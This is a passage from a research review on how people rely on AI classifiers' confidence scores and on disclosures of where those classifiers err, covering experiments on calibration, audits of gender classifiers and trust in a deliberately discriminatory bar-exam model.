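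### People followed confidence that was nearly worthless

A newer experiment appears to show a far larger effect of calibration. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 2026) gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles. After each attempt, people saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence was well calibrated, but by only 2 points where it was miscalibrated.

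Fregosi and colleagues apply the word "calibrated" to single answers, although it normally describes a whole set of scores. They count an answer as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if the reverse was true. The same people worked with the same AI throughout, so the study compares two sets of puzzles, not a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one.

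Under this definition, part of the result could be expected. If people follow the AI's high-confidence answers and reject its low-confidence ones, they will do well on the "calibrated" puzzles and badly on the others because of how the researchers sorted them. The paper's figures show how closely the two comparisons match. Automation bias measures how readily people give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and conservatism bias measures how stubbornly they keep a wrong answer when the AI has the right one. Higher scores are worse on both measures.

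| | "Calibrated" | "Miscalibrated" | High confidence | Low confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 5.96 |

A wrong answer with high confidence is miscalibrated by definition, so both columns in the first row describe the same puzzles and contain the same two numbers.

The experiment does show that people let the confidence labels guide their decisions, even though the labels were hardly better than a coin toss. Fifteen of the 20 answers were labelled "high" or "low" confidence, and eight of those labels were "calibrated". Someone who always accepted high-confidence answers and always rejected low-confidence ones would therefore have been right eight times and wrong seven times. Participants had little chance of discovering how unreliable the labels were, because they solved only about a quarter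 of such puzzles unaided and the procedure didn't include telling them which answers were right.

People also found the AI's help more useful when its confidence was high (2.48 out of 4, against 1.87 when it was low). The difference between "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" answers was much smaller, 2.21 against 2.09. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the mismatch without being able to name it. Some people may also have known whether an answer was right because they had solved that puzzle.

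### Why repairing the scores sometimes changes nothing

Nizri and colleagues tested whether correcting a real model's inaccurate confidence scores helps, and found almost no effect. In one experiment, 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw a model's estimate of whether the borrower would repay. Each person went through 20 cases, saw what had happened after each, and rated their trust in the model.

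The repair cut the average gap between scores and outcomes from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But people shown the repaired scores reported no more trust than people shown the original ones, and their decisions followed the scores about as closely.

This seems to contradict the experiments with city photographs, where a gap of 10 points made a clear difference. The disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Nizri and colleagues calculated the correlation between the displayed probabilities and people's decisions, which is high if people cancel more readily on days with a higher chance of rain. Correlation ignores the general level, so it could be exactly the same if every forecast were 10 points too high and people cancelled too many outings as a result. Their correction also never reverses the order of two cases, so people who judge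 days by comparing their chances of rain would behave much the same with or without it. The experiments show that calibration didn't make people follow the scores more closely, but they leave open whether it improved their decisions.

Nizri and colleagues got people to follow the scores more closely by exaggerating them. According to prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to "90%" as though it meant 80%, designers can compensate by showing 90% when the true chance is 80%. In both experiments, people's decisions followed the forecasts significantly more closely with calibrated scores adjusted this way than with calibrated scores alone. Their trust ratings didn't change.

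Some of that may be arithmetic, because stretched scores vary more from case to case, which makes their influence easier to detect amid the noise in people's answers. But arithmetic can't explain all of it, because another group saw similarly stretched probabilities that were unrelated to the outcomes, and their decisions followed the scores less closely.

Fregosi and colleagues mention a related 2022 study in which Vodrahalli and colleagues made an AI look more confident than it was, and people's accuracy improved. This makes sense if people stick too closely to their own first answers, since exaggerated confidence then pushes them towards the answers of a more accurate AI. But someone reading a film statistic has no first answer, so showing them 90% when the true figure is 80% misinforms them, and any calculation based on the 90% will be wrong.

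### Learning to discount a biased score

People who use a system every day might learn to make their own corrections. Li and Steyvers tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, a cloud of coloured dots moved on the screen for a second, and an AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence. Participants then judged whether the AI was right. The colours were in fact equally common, so participants could not check the answer by looking, and the confidence score was their only clue. After each round, they found out whether they had judged correctly.

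The AI was right half the time, and its scores came in four versions.

| The AI's confidence | Judged correctly, rounds 1–10 | Judged correctly, rounds 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten. A score that is consistently too high therefore does little lasting harm to someone who gets feedback every time. A reversed score is much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people never got reliably above chance (the cut-off was 60% correct in the last 20 rounds), compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

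These results make confidence scores look more useful than they would be with a real gender classifier. Li and Steyvers built the scores so that an ideal observer could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. Once people with the overconfident AI had learned that "50%" meant "almost certainly wrong", they could easily spot its mistakes. A real gender classifier gives high scores to many of its wrong answers, and people can't learn to spot those from the score alone, however much they practice.

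To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers use a formula with two numbers for each person. If c is the displayed confidence and v is the chance that the person thinks the AI is right, then:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The number b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Somebody with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. From people's choices, Li and Steyvers estimated that the average participant started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. Putting these into the formula gives the beliefs of a typical beginner:

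| Displayed confidence | Believed chance that the AI is right |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 70% | 77% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 95% | 93% |

On average, beginners overestimated the AI when its confidence was low and took high scores almost literally, but individual responses to the score varied widely.

After each round, the person compares what they expected with what happened and adjusts. For baseline trust the rule is:

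new b = old b + learning rate × (outcome − v)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the AI reports 90% and is wrong, the outcome minus the beginner's v of 0.89 is −0.89. People with the overconfident AI had a learning rate of about 0.46 after its mistakes, so b falls by 0.41, from 0.60 to 0.19. The beginner used to read a score of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right, and now reads it as about 55%. The formula adjusts w in a similar way.

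People who are never told the outcomes have nothing to put into the rule, so they are no better placed than a beginner, however many scores they have seen.

### The reader who cannot check and gets no feedback

None of these experiments put people in the position of the film reader described earlier, who has no picture to look at and never learns which labels were wrong. The table covers the experiments whose conditions are clearest.

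| Experiment | Could people judge a case themselves? | Did they find out what was right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yin and colleagues, speed dates | Yes | Only a total, after 20 cases |
| Ingram and colleagues, pictures | Yes, but half were blurred | No |
| City photographs | Yes, about 65% right alone | Only during practice in the second experiment |
| Fregosi and colleagues, puzzles | Barely, about 26% right alone | No |
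| Nizri and colleagues, rain | No | Yes, every time |
| Li and Steyvers, dots | No | Yes, every time |
| Reader of a film statistic | No | No |

The finding that people take high confidence more or less at face value should carry over fully to this reader. It appeared in the logic puzzles, where people could barely check the answers, and among beginners in the dots task, who couldn't check them at all. The effects were weakest with Ingram and colleagues' pictures, where people could mostly see the answer for themselves. A reader who can see nothing has even less reason to set the score aside, unless they distrust AI altogether.

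Film readers will probably also fail to notice when the AI is overconfident. People shown city photographs did no better than guessing at this, even though they could compare the AI's answers with their own, which film readers can't do.

The encouraging results from the dots task don't apply here, because they depended on feedback in every round. The finding that confidence scores fail to improve joint decisions doesn't apply either, because the reader isn't combining two judgements. For this reader, the score matters only because it affects what they believe about the statistic. Rechkemmer and Yin also found that confidence scores had their largest effect on people's beliefs.

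Nobody has tested how such a reader would respond to a warning that the scores run too high. People with city photographs lost trust in both the answers and the scores, even though they had learned the AI's true accuracy. I expect a reader who has only the warning to lose at least as much trust.

A shop assistant is in a slightly better position, because they can see the customer in person. But they rarely find out that a customer was really 17, so most of their feedback is whether their own judgment matches the classifier's. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people without performance information relied on a model more if its predictions matched their own in cases where they felt sure. For an age classifier, those cases would be customers who are obviously 12 or 60, and agreement on them reveals almost nothing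 about the classifier's accuracy on people near the legal age.

Seeing the classifier's confidence may also affect the shop assistant's own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence that the AI displayed. If a till shows "over 18, 95%", the assistant may well feel surer that the customer looks 18. An instruction to "ask for a document if in doubt" would then protect less than it seems to, because the display has reduced the doubt. A fixed rule, such as asking everyone below a certain score for a document, doesn't depend on how sure the assistant feels.

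For both kinds of user, then, much depends on whether the displayed score is accurate for each group, not only on average. When the invented gender classifier showed a score of 95% for women over 50, it was right only 75% of the time. By the formula for beginners, a typical person would read that score as a 93% chance of being right, which is 18 points too high for these women. Lowering the displayed score to 90%, the correct value on average, would still leave most of that gap.

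## Controlled experiments on telling people where the classifier errs

Lowering every confidence score can't fix errors that mainly affect one group, but telling users which group that is might help. Researchers have tried to show users where a system errs using error counts, pictures, accuracy figures for similar cases, notes beside risky outputs and general warnings. Only Owens and colleagues seem to have done this for a gender classifier, and they compared two formats with each other but not with giving no error information.

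### Four gender classifiers and 1,492 portraits

Owens and colleagues needed a real classifier's mistakes to show people, so they began with an audit. They gathered 1,492 portraits with neutral expressions from seven psychology databases. The people in the portraits had stated their own gender and race, so a correct label matched a person's identity and not a stranger's impression, as in the FairFace data. Between December 2022 and May 2023, the researchers ran the portraits through four systems. (Microsoft and IBM, which *Gender Shades* had tested, no longer offered gender classification to the public.)

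| System | Overall accuracy | Significant gap between women and men? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFace | 72.5% | Yes |
| Face++ | 93.2% | Yes |
| Kairos | 96.3% | No |
| Amazon Rekognition | 98.4% | No |

All four systems misread Black women more often than any other group. In every system, accuracy differed significantly by race among women but not among men. DeepFace labelled only 20.2% of Black women as women, which is worse than chance, and no one could infer this from its overall accuracy of 72.5%. All of Face++'s wrong labels were women labelled as men. It also failed to find a face in 15 portraits, 13 of which showed women.

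### The same mistakes as numbers and as faces

Owens and colleagues chose Kairos for their experiments, which had misclassified 16 of 180 Black women (8.9%) and 6 of 151 Black men (4.0%). They wanted a subtle gap in error rates, because a system as poor as DeepFace might look biased in any format.

One format was a table with four counts: 164 Black women labelled correctly, 16 labelled as men, 145 Black men labelled correctly and 6 labelled as women. The other format was four averaged faces, one for each count. Software made each face by marking 106 landmarks on every portrait in the group, lining the portraits up and blending them. The averaged faces of the women Kairos had labelled correctly and the men it had labelled as women had lighter skin than the other two faces. This suggests that the system associates darker skin with men.

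Owens and colleagues point out that both formats came from the same data, but the two don't give the same information. The table shows only how often Kairos was wrong, while the averaged faces give only a hint of which faces it misread. A viewer can't see that one averaged face blends 164 portraits and another only six. With just six portraits, the lighter skin of the misread men could be chance.

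Every participant saw both formats in random order and believed they came from two companies' algorithms. Participants rated each algorithm from 1 (very biased) to 7 (very unbiased) and its acceptability for three uses, also from 1 to 7. The first experiment had 228 participants, of whom 151 were white. The second had 223 participants, all Black. In the table below, lower numbers mean that people saw more bias or found the use less acceptable.

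| Rating | Mostly white: numbers | Mostly white: faces | Black: numbers | Black: faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom from bias | 4.04 | 3.87 | 4.09 | 3.61 |
| Airport security | 4.19 | 4.11 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
| Identity verification | 4.22 | 4.08 | 4.11 | 3.63 |
| Targeted advertising | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.29 | 3.86 |

The researchers also report effect sizes, calculated as the average difference between the formats divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For bias, the effect size was 0.12 in the mostly white sample (95% interval −0.01 to 0.25) and 0.27 in the Black sample (0.14 to 0.40). For the three uses, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.17 in the mostly white sample, where only the result for advertising was significant, and from 0.28 to 0.30 in the Black sample, where all three results were significant.

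Participants also judged which company's algorithm was more biased. More than half of each sample correctly answered that the two were similar. The rest of the mostly white sample split evenly between the two algorithms. In the Black sample, 30% chose the algorithm with the faces and 18% chose the one with the numbers.

Owens and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the samples. White participants may overlook algorithmic bias, while Black participants often face it themselves. White participants may also be worse at noticing small differences between Black faces. The ratings fit the second reason better. If Black participants were just more alert to bias, they should also have judged the numbers more harshly, but the two samples rated the numbers almost identically (4.09 and 4.04).

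The faces lowered the bias rating by 0.17 points in one sample and 0.48 in the other. Gender probably doesn't explain this difference. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023) found that men and women behaved differently when they chose between models with a gender bias, but men made up 55% of the mostly white sample and 54% of the Black one. The difference of 0.31 points could still be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 0.30 by a rough calculation.

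A lower rating is not necessarily better, because nobody knows the right rating. As calculated earlier for the same counts, the gap between Black women and Black men could be due to chance, so a statistician could defend an answer near the middle of the scale. The participants also saw no figures for white people, so they could not judge racial bias from the numbers. Seeing the faces made people perceive more bias, which could mean that they understood the system better or that they read too much into four pictures.

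The more serious limitation is that every participant saw the bias in some form. Their ratings all averaged about 4, but people who knew nothing about the errors might have given a 5 or a 3, so the experiments can't show whether disclosing the errors raised or lowered anyone's opinion of the system. Including a third company that published only its total, 309 right out of 331, would have provided that comparison. The participants also never used the classifier, so the experiments didn't measure reliance on it.

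### An accuracy figure for similar people

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) did include people who saw no information about errors, but the task was to judge income rather than gender or age. The study asked 272 Americans whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education, job type and weekly hours. Most participants had help from a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right about 80% of the time.

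To find out where the forest went wrong, the researchers trained another decision tree to predict whether the forest would be right about a given person. This tree sorted similar people into groups that differed in how often the forest was right, and the researchers calculated the forest's accuracy for each group. A participant might therefore read "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%" beside an answer, which is equivalent to a group error rate of 17.5%. The tree predicted the forest's mistakes with only 66% accuracy, on data balanced so that guessing would give 50%.

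After ten practice cases, people judged 40 more for a bonus, and they learned the right answer after each one. There were five groups.

| What people saw besides the person's details | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and its overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| The answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

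Only the last two groups scored significantly higher than people without an AI. But the researchers recruited the people without an AI separately, so that comparison isn't properly randomized. Comparisons among the groups that had an AI are more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned people to them. People who saw the AI's confidence along with its answer scored 3.5 points higher than those who saw only the answer, and people who saw its accuracy for similar people scored 2.5 points higher. Both differences have a margin of error of roughly 3.4 points, so showing confidence had a barely detectable effect, and showing accuracy for similar people had no detectable effect.

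The gains are also small in absolute terms. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases (80%), so someone who accepted every answer would have got 32 right. The most successful group averaged 33.

The pattern of reliance is more informative. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that in four of them the displayed figure was below 80%, a fair warning, and in the other four it was above 80%, which was misleading. They report reliance as odds. Converted into percentages for a 37-year-old with a typical practice score, their results come to roughly the following:

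| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | When it was wrong and the figure was high | When it was wrong and the figure was low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's answer | 92% | 84% | 63% |
| Plus overall accuracy | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| Plus confidence | 96% | 94% | 51% |
| Plus accuracy for similar people | 96% | 91% | 49% |

Showing people either the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people made them significantly less likely to follow its mistakes when the figure was low, and significantly more likely to when it was high. Behzad and colleagues conclude that accuracy for similar people produced slightly better-calibrated trust than confidence did, but report that the differences were not significant.

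Even people who saw no figure followed the misleading mistakes more often than other mistakes (84% versus 63%). Presumably, people also tend to misjudge the unusual cases that the AI gets wrong.

Most of the improvement in scores came from people doubting right answers less. Compared with seeing only the answer, seeing the confidence led the typical person to accept about 1.2 more of the 32 right answers. It also led them to catch about 0.5 more of the four mistakes shown with low confidence but 0.4 fewer of the four shown with high confidence, so they hardly got better at catching mistakes overall. With a classifier that makes most of its mistakes confidently, people might have caught fewer mistakes than they did when they saw only the answer.

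At the end, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they had trusted the AI's suggestions and how well they knew how it made them. Neither rating differed significantly between the groups that had an AI, even though these groups had relied on it differently.

Such figures are harder to provide for a face classifier because it would have to infer each person's group from the photograph, whereas the income tool already had each person's age and education. In the invented example from the start, labels were right for 70% of women over 50 and 88% of everyone else. If that classifier estimated a 60-year-old woman's age as 45, it would display 88% beside her label instead of 70%, and the warning would be missing where it is most needed.

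### Notes beside the difficult cases

People can easily stop noticing a figure shown beside every output. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) instead displayed a note only when a case belonged to a type that the AI often got wrong. Such a note is a cue about a category of cases, while a confidence score is a cue about one output, to use the terms of *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people deal with AI errors.

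The experiment had 225 participants and three tasks.

| Task | Types of case that got a note |
| --- | --- |
| Telling fake hotel reviews from real ones | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks |
| Naming what a satellite picture shows | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses |
| Naming birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker |

For each task, about 25 people worked alone, 25 had help from a simulated AI, and 25 had the AI's help along with notes such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Everyone judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of the five cases of one difficult type and one of the five cases of the other.

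Cabrera and colleagues describe two ways the notes helped. One was that people overrode the AI where it was weak, though this happened clearly only with the woodpeckers. People who had the AI without notes did worse on woodpeckers than people working alone, because they accepted its wrong answers, and the notes corrected this. The satellite notes made no significant difference overall, probably because people were right about 90% of the time on their own and spotted the AI's mistakes anyway.

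The notes didn't help people with the difficult reviews either. This is surprising because every review is either real or fake, so if the AI labels 20% of a certain type correctly, always choosing the opposite label will be right for the other 80%. Cabrera and colleagues think that participants didn't know whether to override the AI. They might have done better with the instruction "for this type of review, the opposite is usually true".

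The other, unexpected benefit was that people who saw notes on the difficult cases seemed to rely more on the AI for the ordinary ones, where that reliance was justified. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI looks more dependable once its mistakes fall into a few predictable types. Behzad and colleagues similarly found that most of the gain came from accepting correct answers.

The evidence for this second benefit is weak, though. On ordinary reviews, people with only the AI were about 13 points more accurate than people working alone, and people with both the AI and the notes were about 20 points more accurate. With so few people per group, the difference between 13 and 20 could be chance. The difference in overall scores could be too. For reviews and birds, people with the AI and the notes did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better than people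 with only the AI.

The instructions may also have made the notes look more useful than they are. Every participant with an AI read that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of these 30 cases. The notes partly corrected that false claim, so they might help less if participants were given an accurate figure.

How soon the notes helped seems to have depended on the task. With satellite pictures and birds, people who had the notes were more accurate from the start than people who had only the AI. With reviews, both groups started at a similar accuracy, and that of people with notes then rose by about 0.6 points with each review, or some 18 points over the 30 reviews. In all three tasks, people with and without notes gave the AI similar ratings for helpfulness, trust and their wish to use it again.

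A note beside a gender classifier's label should give the error rate among people who receive that label. "Wrong for 9% of Black women" would not help there, because a user who knew that the person was a woman wouldn't need the label. Of the 161 Black people in the test whom Kairos labelled as men, 16 (10%) were women, and of the 170 whom it labelled as women, 6 (3.5%) were men. So a note could read "about 10 in 100 Black people whom this system labels 'man' are women", as long as the user's pictures contain a similar mix of women and men.

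Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave people the same kind of information in a lesson before they started. In the team's earlier work, participants tried to describe for themselves where an AI went wrong. Only half got it right, and those who did made significantly better decisions.

For the new experiments, software wrote the descriptions. It found groups of similar cases in which people had relied on the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when it was right. A language model described each group in plain words, and the software then refined the description by checking for cases it wrongly included or left out. Each finished description became a rule for people to use or ignore the AI's answer in those cases.

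The lesson raised accuracy by 5.2% compared with no lesson when people had to spot traffic lights in noisy pictures. It had no effect when they answered multiple-choice questions, and displaying the advice during that task without the lesson made their answers worse. A lesson about faces might work more like the one about traffic lights, because users can see at a glance whether a face is blurred or in shadow, but this has not been tested.

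### Bias that works through a stand-in

Some model errors are hard to recognise even for people who know about them. A model can treat women worse without any record of their gender if it uses a proxy, a detail correlated with gender. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether telling people about such a bias leads to fairer decisions.

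In their experiment, 350 people saw an AI's predictions of whether loan applicants would repay on time, and judged the same question themselves. The AI was designed to favour men. For every ten applicants, it predicted repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, and the AI was biased against women's colleges. Some in each group also saw a bar chart explaining how much each detail had counted for or against the applicant.

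The explanations alone led people to accept fewer women. People whose chart displayed gender evidently noticed the unfairness, since they rated the AI's fairness 0.89 points lower on a five-point scale than people without a chart did, yet they accepted 13 percentage points fewer women. People whose chart displayed the university didn't notice any unfairness, and they accepted 7 points fewer women.

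After judging ten applicants, participants learned that the AI had predicted repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and that this gap broke a common rule of thumb for discrimination. Some of those who saw the applicants' universities also got a chart of which colleges were associated with women. All participants then judged ten more applicants. The table shows what changed. Its last column is the share of women accepted divided by the share of men accepted, so 1 means equal acceptance rates. The AI's ratio was 0.67.

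| What people learned | Explanations? | Change in fairness rating | Change in ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal rates (gender visible) | No | −0.29 (could be chance) | +0.09 (could be chance) |
| Unequal rates (gender visible) | Yes | −0.01 (could be chance) | +0.09 (could be chance) |
| Unequal rates (university visible) | No | −0.21 (could be chance) | +0.04 (could be chance) |
| Unequal rates (university visible) | Yes | −0.43 | +0.10 |
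| Unequal rates and the link to colleges | No | −0.42 | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Unequal rates and the link to colleges | Yes | −0.66 | +0.16 |

Telling people only about the unequal rates, without explanations, had no detectable effect. Telling them about the colleges as well made them see the AI as less fair, but their decisions became significantly fairer only if they also had explanations.

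Even that success is smaller than it looks, because the disclosures mostly undid the harm done by the explanations. People who had both explanations and disclosures did not treat women and men significantly more equally than people who had neither.

The experiment also had no group that judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure, so some of the change might have come from practice. Before the disclosure, a questionnaire asked everyone whether the AI was fair across genders, which could have made them think about the issue anyway. Fairness here means equal acceptance rates, and the researchers had altered the data so that women repaid less often. Accepting more women was therefore bound to reduce accuracy, which fell by one or two points.

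Participants' comments help explain why knowing about a bias was often not enough. Some forgot which colleges were women's colleges, or thought that the mixed ones were mainly for men. One participant recognised a women's college unaided but didn't know how to tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased. Others gave the AI the benefit of the doubt, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

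Skin tone could be a stand-in of this kind for a gender classifier. The averaged faces from Kairos suggest that its classifier may have treated darker skin as a sign that a face was male. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that publishing unequal error rates wouldn't be enough for users to recognise this in a particular case, and that they would also need to be told about skin tone.

### Changes in belief and changes in behaviour

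*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* reports an experiment on general warnings, in which 500 people saw either a standard disclaimer or a set of cards about the risks of asking chatbots about health. The cards lowered trust moderately (effect size 0.45), and cards about health lowered it more than cards about risks in general. But people didn't feel any surer about when to rely on a chatbot. Those who knew more about AI did feel surer with the cards than with the disclaimer, while those who disliked analytical thinking felt less sure.

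Feeling less sure isn't necessarily bad, because among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who understood chatbots least were the most confident that they knew when to rely on one. The experiment didn't test whether anyone's decisions improved.

| What people learned | Beliefs and ratings | Reliance | Accuracy of decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error counts or averaged faces (Owens and colleagues) | Black participants saw more bias in the faces | Not measured | Not measured |
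| Accuracy for similar people (Behzad and colleagues) | No difference | Rose or fell with the figure | Up 2.5 points, could be chance |
| Notes on difficult cases (Cabrera and colleagues) | No difference | More overriding for woodpeckers | Higher for woodpeckers |
| Rules in a lesson (Mozannar and colleagues) | – | – | Higher for traffic lights, unchanged for questions |
| Unequal rates and the stand-in (Goyal and colleagues) | AI seemed less fair | Accepted more women, but only with explanations | Slightly lower |
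| General warnings (*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*) | Trust fell | Not measured | Not measured |

Participants often changed their decisions without changing their opinions of the AI, or the reverse. The notes and the figures for similar people affected what participants did but not how much they reported trusting the AI. Learning about the women's colleges without explanations affected their reported trust but not their decisions. We therefore can't use Owens and colleagues' ratings of bias to predict whether people who see a gender classifier's errors would use it more carefully.

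Information about an AI can also help people use it better without changing how often they use it. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), participants earned coins by making decisions themselves or handing them to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Partial information about the systems didn't change how often participants handed over decisions, but those who had it earned more than those with no information, except when poor systems were most common. Presumably it helped them choose a better system or judge better when to use one.

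Information about a classifier's errors seems to improve decisions when people can tell which cases it applies to and have something better to do in those cases. The woodpecker notes met both conditions because they appeared beside the right pictures and people could tell the two species apart on their own. The unequal loan rates met neither, because they didn't show which women the AI had treated unfairly and participants had no better way to judge who would repay. For an age classifier at a till, a note such as "often wrong for customers who look 16 to 20, so ask for a document" would meet both.

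Removing the bias from the model would make some disclosures unnecessary. Von Felten and colleagues varied the training data of an AI that helped 46 participants distinguish colds, flu and dengue fever, and told them nothing about its errors. Participants became worse at judging when to rely on the AI if its training data contained too many dengue cases, but got better over time if the data was balanced.

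None of these experiments helps much in understanding readers of film statistics, because participants either dealt with one case at a time or rated a system as a whole. A reader who learns that a classifier misses 20% of women and mislabels 2% of men has no single label to override, but needs to recognize that a reported count of 410 women out of 1,000 people is too low. Researchers could test this with a single question, but nobody seems to have done so.

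## Experiments on how information about a biased model changes trust in it

Besides where a system errs, developers tell users things such as who built it, how accurate it is overall and what data it was trained on. Even when true, this information can make people trust an unfair model more. Other experiments found that clearer information made people trust an unfair model less. None of these experiments used a gender or age classifier. Their models assessed law graduates, loan applicants, investments and facial expressions, the last of which is closest to demographic classification.

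### True details that hid an unfair rule

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately unfair model using records of about 20,000 people who took the American bar exam between 1991 and 1997. The model predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass, regardless of grades, class rank or anything else.

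This model is right 93.7% of the time, which sounds good until one learns that 94.8% of the candidates passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would therefore be more accurate. The two rules differ only on Black men, so the model must have been wrong about more than half of them. (The gap of 1.1 points comes to about 220 of 20,000 candidates, which is how many more Black men passed than failed.)

Stated accuracy can mislead in the same way with faces. In the earlier example of a film with 1,000 faces, 895 belonged to people aged 50 or under. A program that labelled every face "50 or under" would be right 89.5% of the time, so the classifier's 93.1% accuracy is only 3.6 points higher.

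Correll and colleagues asked 83 people to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model. Twenty-eight people saw nothing else. Another 27 also saw accuracy statistics for the model as a whole. The remaining 28 saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

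Everything on the screen was correct, but the researchers had chosen it to mislead. For example, they showed the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which could have revealed that the model predicts every Black man will fail.

People with the full display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups together. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. The ratings rose too:

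| Average rating | Basic display | With accuracy statistics | Full display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the model (total score) | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Fairness across races (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Perceived racial fairness rose only when people saw the accuracy statistics, although overall accuracy doesn't measure differences between races. The rise was only just significant, with fewer than 30 people per group, and ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics didn't differ significantly.

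The higher agreement has a second possible explanation. Nearly all candidates passed, so the three similar ones would usually have passed too. That gives participants a decent reason to predict a pass, whatever they think of the model. Since the model also predicts a pass for everyone except Black men, agreement would rise even if trust didn't. But trust ratings did rise, so this probably isn't the full explanation.

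The model used only race and gender. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified the information it used, and nobody identified it fully. With the basic display, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. One participant wrote of the model that "it has no racial or gender bias".

No group of participants saw error rates by race. The model's error rate was 100% among Black men who passed the exam, and showing that figure would have revealed the model's bias. The experiment therefore shows that an overall error figure can reassure people when the group figures are missing, not that accurate error figures mislead them.

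### Diverse data and biased results

Developers can also reassure people by describing the training data. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (Chen and Sundar, 2024) reports an experiment with 597 people, some of whom saw signs that the training data or the people who labelled it were racially diverse. Either sign made participants expect the system to be fairer and trust it more. Chen and Sundar explain this by the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge something by how well it matches their picture of a type. On this explanation, a system with diverse data matches people's picture of a fair system.

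Expecting a system to be fair could raise people's trust in it even when they then saw it treat races unequally, according to a finding from Chen's dissertation summarised in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023). Inviting users to give feedback did not significantly change their willingness to rely on a biased system, according to Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*. When the system was unbiased, the invitation put some white users off because they took it as a sign that the system was less useful.

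Diverse training data is only weak evidence that a classifier is fair. One of the gender classifiers that Bahiru and colleagues trained on the most balanced face datasets still classified only 55% of Black women correctly.

In their 2023 experiment, Chen and Sundar told 430 people about a fictitious system called "Emotion Reader" that recognises facial expressions. Participants first saw a sample of its training pictures of happy and sad faces, with either all of them labelled correctly or half labelled wrongly. A third of the participants then saw no results, a third saw the system classify two white and two Black faces correctly, and a third saw it get both white faces right and both Black faces wrong.

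Chen and Sundar measured three kinds of trust, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Cognitive trust is the belief that the system is competent and reliable, affective trust is an emotional bond with it, and behavioural trust is willingness to act on its advice. The table shows how much the well-labelled sample raised each kind by making the training data seem more credible. (These figures are for people who had watched someone else label faces. The results were similar for people who did some labelling themselves.)

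| Kind of trust | No results shown | Unbiased results | Biased results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive | +1.35 | +0.66 | +0.04 (could be chance) |
| Affective | +1.60 | +1.29 | +1.08 |
| Behavioural | +2.32 | +1.78 | +1.39 |

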